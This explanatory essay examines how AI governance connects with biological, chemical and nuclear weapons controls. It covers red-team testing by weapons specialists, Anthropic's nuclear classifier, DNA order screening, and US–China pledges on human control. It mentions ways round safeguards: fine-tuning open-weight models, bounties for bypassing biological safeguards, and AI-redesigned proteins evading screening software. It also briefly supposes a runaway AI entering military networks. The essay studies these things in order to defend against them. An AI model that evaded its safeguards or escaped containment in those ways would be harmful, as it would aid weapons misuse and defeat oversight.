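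Technical differences only partly explain why chemical and biological weapons have separate treaties. Rhodes and Kemp point out that governments originally dealt with both together, in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. In 1968 Britain proposed separating them because it thought a ban on biological weapons could come sooner. The Soviet Union objected at first but agreed in 1971. The biological treaty opened for signature in 1972 and the chemical one in 1993.

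Negotiating on biological and chemical weapons separately therefore brought a biological ban about two decades earlier, but the ban had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. A joint treaty might have produced inspections for both kinds of weapon in 1993, or it might have failed altogether.

A package deal can reduce the number of inspection types a state accepts. Suppose a state has a 70% chance of accepting each of three types of inspection, and its decisions are independent. If it can choose among them, it will accept 2.1 on average. If it must take all three or none, and one objection makes it refuse, the chance that it accepts is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, and the average falls to about 1.0. Packages sometimes help, because a government may accept one rule to get another it wants, but this works best when no part of the package threatens its security.

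The treaties also impose different obligations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for now, while the other two treaties ban biological and chemical weapons for every member. Membership differs too. Israel has joined neither the nuclear nor the biological treaty, and has signed but not ratified the chemical one. A joint inspectorate would have to apply different rules to the same country depending on the weapon. Resolution 1540 could avoid this problem because it covers private groups, which are not allowed any of these weapons.

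Iraq came closest to being an exception. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a special commission to inspect Iraq's biological, chemical and missile programmes, while the IAEA remained responsible for nuclear inspections, with the commission's help. The inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted making biological weapons agents. Combined inspections can evidently work, but Iraq had just lost a war and was under severe sanctions. Nobody could impose such terms on the United States or China to inspect their AI laboratories.

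Scientific advice could be an easier way to bring AI into the existing treaties. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute proposes that a subsidiary body in the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review process regularly evaluate new technologies. He also wants the discussion to go beyond AI in nuclear command, because drones, cyberattacks and attacks on satellites could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one. Members of the biological weapons treaty are discussing a science review, and the chemical weapons inspectorate already has a scientific advisory board. The three groups of scientists could compare their findings on AI without needing the right to enter laboratories or data centres.

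## Practice since 2023: measures that join AI with biological and nuclear safety

While diplomats debate whether the old treaties can cover AI, officials and companies have been linking the fields through smaller measures. They test AI models with the help of weapons specialists, check orders for synthetic DNA, promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons and set up ways to report AI incidents. Most of these measures address a single overlap between AI and an older danger, and none needed an authority over all three risks.

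### Testing models with weapons specialists

AI testers often cannot judge a model's answers about weapons, so the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023 both draw on expertise from other parts of government.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute set up a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS, in November 2024. An announcement by its parent body, NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, lists the founding members as the Defense Department, Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. They design tests together and try to get models to give dangerous help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

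Developers take part voluntarily, and often give testers a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. They do this because a model that refuses every question can seem to know less than it does, and testers need to know what an attacker would get by getting past the refusals. The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That month it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which allow tests in classified settings.

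TRAINS is a standing link between separate bodies, and it partly overcame the secrecy problem by bringing in people who already had security clearance. It is also the only measure here that puts nuclear and biological specialists in the same group. However, they are there because each has questions about AI models, and a nuclear laboratory and a medical research agency may have little to tell each other.

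Britain's AI Security Institute works in a similar way, with help from the defence ministry's science laboratory. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including its knowledge of biology and skill at cyberattacks. Landau recommended this kind of overlap.

The American half of the partnership has since weakened. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has had no permanent head for months. It has also stopped publishing its reports on particular AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August. Former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that findings will be softened to please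 the industry, while others think a link to the president could bring the institute more money and attention.

Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether any of the 40 evaluations changed a company's plans. A chemistry test that CAISSI developed with the company Scale AI gives a partial view. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. About 30 models got roughly half right, and the best got about two-thirds. The models usually answered even the questions they had identified as possibly dangerous. Most people who ask such questions are presumably chemists or students, so answering isn't necessarily a failure. But the researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, and the models did not.

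An American order of June 2026 set up another testing scheme, but only for cyberattacks. The National Security Agency writes the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks developers for up to 30 days' early access to those models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch the agency's mistakes, and proposes using government-funded research centres as independent assessors. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. Secrecy may well be necessary for the test questions, but it is harder to justify for the rules on who decides.

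### A filter for nuclear questions

The nuclear safeguard that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began as a test of this kind. In April 2024 NNSA specialists started trying to get weapons information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. They worked in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

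After a year of testing, the two sides started to build a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones much as a spam filter sorts email. Secrecy and privacy both got in the way. The NNSA could not hand over classified knowledge, and Anthropic would not hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how they managed:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff read it.
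2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic invented test prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. The NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the test.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

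The classifier raised no false alarms, so every error was a harmful prompt that it missed. These errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, which means about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (0.038 ÷ 0.052). If the test used 300 prompts in total, only about 80 were harmless.

A perfect score on 80 harmless prompts is encouraging but not conclusive. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of getting all 80 right. In real use, nearly all conversations that mention nuclear weapons are harmless, so the same error rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms in every 100,000 of them.

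The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of its real traffic, flagging people who were discussing news from the Middle East. A second step, which looks at several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic reports no case involving a real would-be bomb-maker, so the evidence covers how well the classifier sorts text but not how much it lowers nuclear risk.

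This shared measure grew out of a standing link. Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but they are free to ignore it. The filter also protects only models that run on a company's own computers, so it would not check the use of a private copy for the NNSA's warning signs. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights, and that users can remove its safeguards by training it further.

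### Checking orders for DNA

A private copy of a model still can't produce a physical virus. Most laboratories that want a particular piece of DNA order it from a company by sending the sequence as a text file. Screening these orders works whether the customer got the design from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague, so it is a useful second barrier where safeguards on the AI model fail.

American officials first asked companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA in 2010, in voluntary guidance. President Biden's executive order on AI called for a screening framework in October 2023. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) presented the resulting *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) as a way to manage the risks of AI. This made a biological control part of AI policy without merging a biological agency with an AI one.

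A company that follows the framework checks who the customer is and whether the sequence is dangerous. It reports suspicious orders to the FBI, keeps records and protects its data, as *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening* summarises. The framework also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. Manufacturers should build the same check into the machine, so that it runs before any DNA comes out, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

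Enforcement depends on federal research funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from the US health department's preparedness office, describes the rule as a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. Scientists with such funding must buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screen orders. The government could impose this condition without a new law from Congress, but it does not bind private companies or hobbyists who take no federal money.

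Even that rule has been unsettled for most of its life.

| Date | American screening policy |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Voluntary guidance |
| October 2023 | Biden's AI order calls for a framework |
| April 2024 | The White House publishes it |
| May 2025 | President Trump orders its revision or replacement within 90 days |
| July 2026 | Still no replacement |
| 13 October 2026 | Date set for screening by function as well as resemblance |
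| By 23 November 2026 | A new policy |

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the earlier steps and concludes that the 2025 order left it uncertain what would come next. Legis1 confirms that the 90-day deadline had long passed by July 2026. It adds that industry moved faster, with OpenAI offering up to $50,000 to people who found ways past ChatGPT's biological safeguards. According to Newsroom America, a think tank's technology update on 23 November covered the new policy.

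The new U.S. DNA screening policy still covers only federal grantees. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress has to cover the rest and that the text of a law already exists. In 2025, the group ARI had asked for clearer legal authority, including over benchtop machines (*Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*). In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping (GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*).

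Partial coverage protects less than it seems to, because even if nine out of ten suppliers screen their orders, a customer who wants to avoid checks can look for the tenth. Suppliers that do screen also make mistakes. Edison, Toner and Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that they had ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, with the FBI's knowledge, and that 36 had sent them.

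AI makes DNA orders harder to screen. Screening software traditionally looks for sequences that resemble those of known dangerous organisms. In 2025 a Microsoft-led team, Wittmann and colleagues, described using AI to redesign harmful proteins on a computer so that their sequences looked different but the proteins might still work. Existing software missed many of them. After several software makers updated their programs, these caught on average 97% of the designs most likely to work. AI specialists and DNA companies found this weakness and mostly fixed it together, without a regulator overseeing both groups.

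The October 2026 change was supposed to make such checks normal by having companies catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that less than two weeks before the date, the government still had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to comply. Judging what a sequence does is much harder than matching its text, and small companies may have nobody who can do it.

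Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is fairly hopeful about a US law requiring screening, because both parties see screening as a security matter and the industry wants binding rules. Congressional gridlock and the limits of each agency's authority are still obstacles. If the United States let only suppliers that screen orders sell to American customers, foreign companies might adopt the rules to keep those customers, even without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening.

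DNA screening serves both AI and biological safety, but there is no standing link yet between AI companies and DNA suppliers, since nothing in the framework's main steps has an AI company warn a supplier about a user. NIST already works on both sides of such a link, because it houses the AI centre CAISI and runs a programme described in its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) go further and treat AI models, biological data, design tools and DNA orders as parts of one threat, to be met with prevention, detection, attribution and response. Their approach would bring AI and biology much closer together, but it gives no particular reason to add nuclear weapons. Forecasters expected AI safeguards and mandatory screening to cancel most of the extra epidemic risk from AI, but the United States doesn't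 require screening.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had suspended arms control talks with Washington that July over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The two leaders could still agree because the principle required no inspections, required neither country to give up weapons, and ruled out something that neither was known to want. A month later Congress passed a defence law that adopted a similar principle as American policy.

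The Lima statement covers the decision to launch but does not mention the systems that detect an attack, identify targets or advise a president who may have only minutes to respond. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few. A government could keep to the Lima statement and still give an officer satellite data, analysis and a recommended response that all came from connected AI systems. That officer might have no independent reason to doubt any of it.

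For systems close to nuclear weapons, the Federation of American Scientists recommends stricter approval as the risk rises, independent review, records that investigators can check later, and tests of how people behave when they use the system. Each country could adopt these measures on its own.

Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reported that China's account did include a line that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

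Bessent's formula covers all military decisions, not just nuclear ones, but "involved" could mean as little as being told. China's phrase is stronger but general, and doesn't refer specifically to weapons. The 2024 statement is narrower than either but is still the clearest on nuclear use. Russia, which has the largest nuclear stockpile, was not a party to it.

The Lima statement counts as a shared measure, though a limited one, because it is a rule meant to reduce a risk where AI and nuclear weapons meet. The two governments got past their quarrel over arms control by choosing a promise that nobody could check, but the lack of verification is also the statement's main weakness. It may still have some value inside each government, because an officer who objects to an automated system can now quote the president in support.

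### Reporting incidents

The American and Chinese governments have also started to talk about AI accidents. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous.

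A channel like this is a standing link between governments. It could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate cyberattack, which could matter a great deal if the system had got into a military network. But the link only works if the other government answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

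In the United States, CAISI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during AI training and testing. They include watching for unexpected behaviour, shutting it down, confirming that the system is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices would apply to cases like the Hugging Face attack. The agencies based them on ordinary cybersecurity practice and needed no help from the biological or nuclear fields.

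In October 2026 Trump announced a broader body that sits above these efforts, the "Super Intelligence Force", named with his preferred term for AI. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) names four leaders: the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton; the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; the Pentagon's research chief; and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

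The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which set a deadline 120 days later, in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to assess three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of models. None of the three names nuclear weapons, though "dual-use applications" could include them.

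The Super Intelligence Force also plans a system for AI laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and ways around their safeguards, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in Stan's (2026) *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The force discussed no new laws at its first meeting, but its charter includes the question of whether reporting should be legally required, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Newsroom America reported that by late November the force had made recommendations on liability for cyberattacks.

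So far this is shared assessment, but it could become a standing link if the warning system comes into use. The force's chair reports directly to the president, which gives it a rank that many coordinating offices lack, but no statute establishes it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised it for having no lasting strategy backed by Congress, and the history of the White House health unit suggests that a president can close such a body as quickly as he opened it.

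### Two readings of the record

An opponent of joint governance could conclude that this cooperation is enough, because specialists found ways to share what they had to offer. The NNSA and Anthropic dealt with secrecy by inventing prompts, and AI researchers helped DNA companies repair their software. The main obstacles now are small budgets, missing laws and promises nobody can verify. A single agency for AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons would still depend on the same Congress for funding and legislation. On this view, the next step is to complete the existing measures, starting with DNA orders that no federal grant pays for.

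Others think these measures address the points where risks meet but not the conditions that make all the risks worse. *AI Convergence*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, distinguishes two ways in which AI can combine with other dangers, through the technologies themselves and through the security environment. Filters and DNA checks address the first but do nothing about rivalry between great powers, which belongs to the second. The World Internet Conference blames a zero-sum mindset for reducing the opportunities for cooperation on AI, although its contributors, many of them Chinese, focus mainly on export controls and say less about China's part in the rivalry. In the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), Angela Kellett writes that AI changes the "speed, scale, complexity, and interaction" of existing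 risks. A committee that tests one model at a time could easily miss such a change.

The second reading identifies a real gap, but a common authority would have no more power over the rivalry between Washington and Beijing than existing agencies do. A joint office could still provide shared assessment by showing a president how a decision on chips or missiles affects the other risks. The Super Intelligence Force could do some of this by February if its science advisers look beyond their three headings.

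Almost nobody has measured outcomes, so it isn't possible to tell from the record which reading is right. The available data consist of counts of evaluations, scores on invented prompts and lists of suppliers that failed a test, with no estimate of how many attacks or false alarms any of these measures prevented. The cause of a future disaster would be more informative. Better links and a wider law might have stopped a disaster that began with an unscreened DNA order. But every measure described here could work as designed and still not prevent one that began when two governments each skipped their safety tests to stay ahead.
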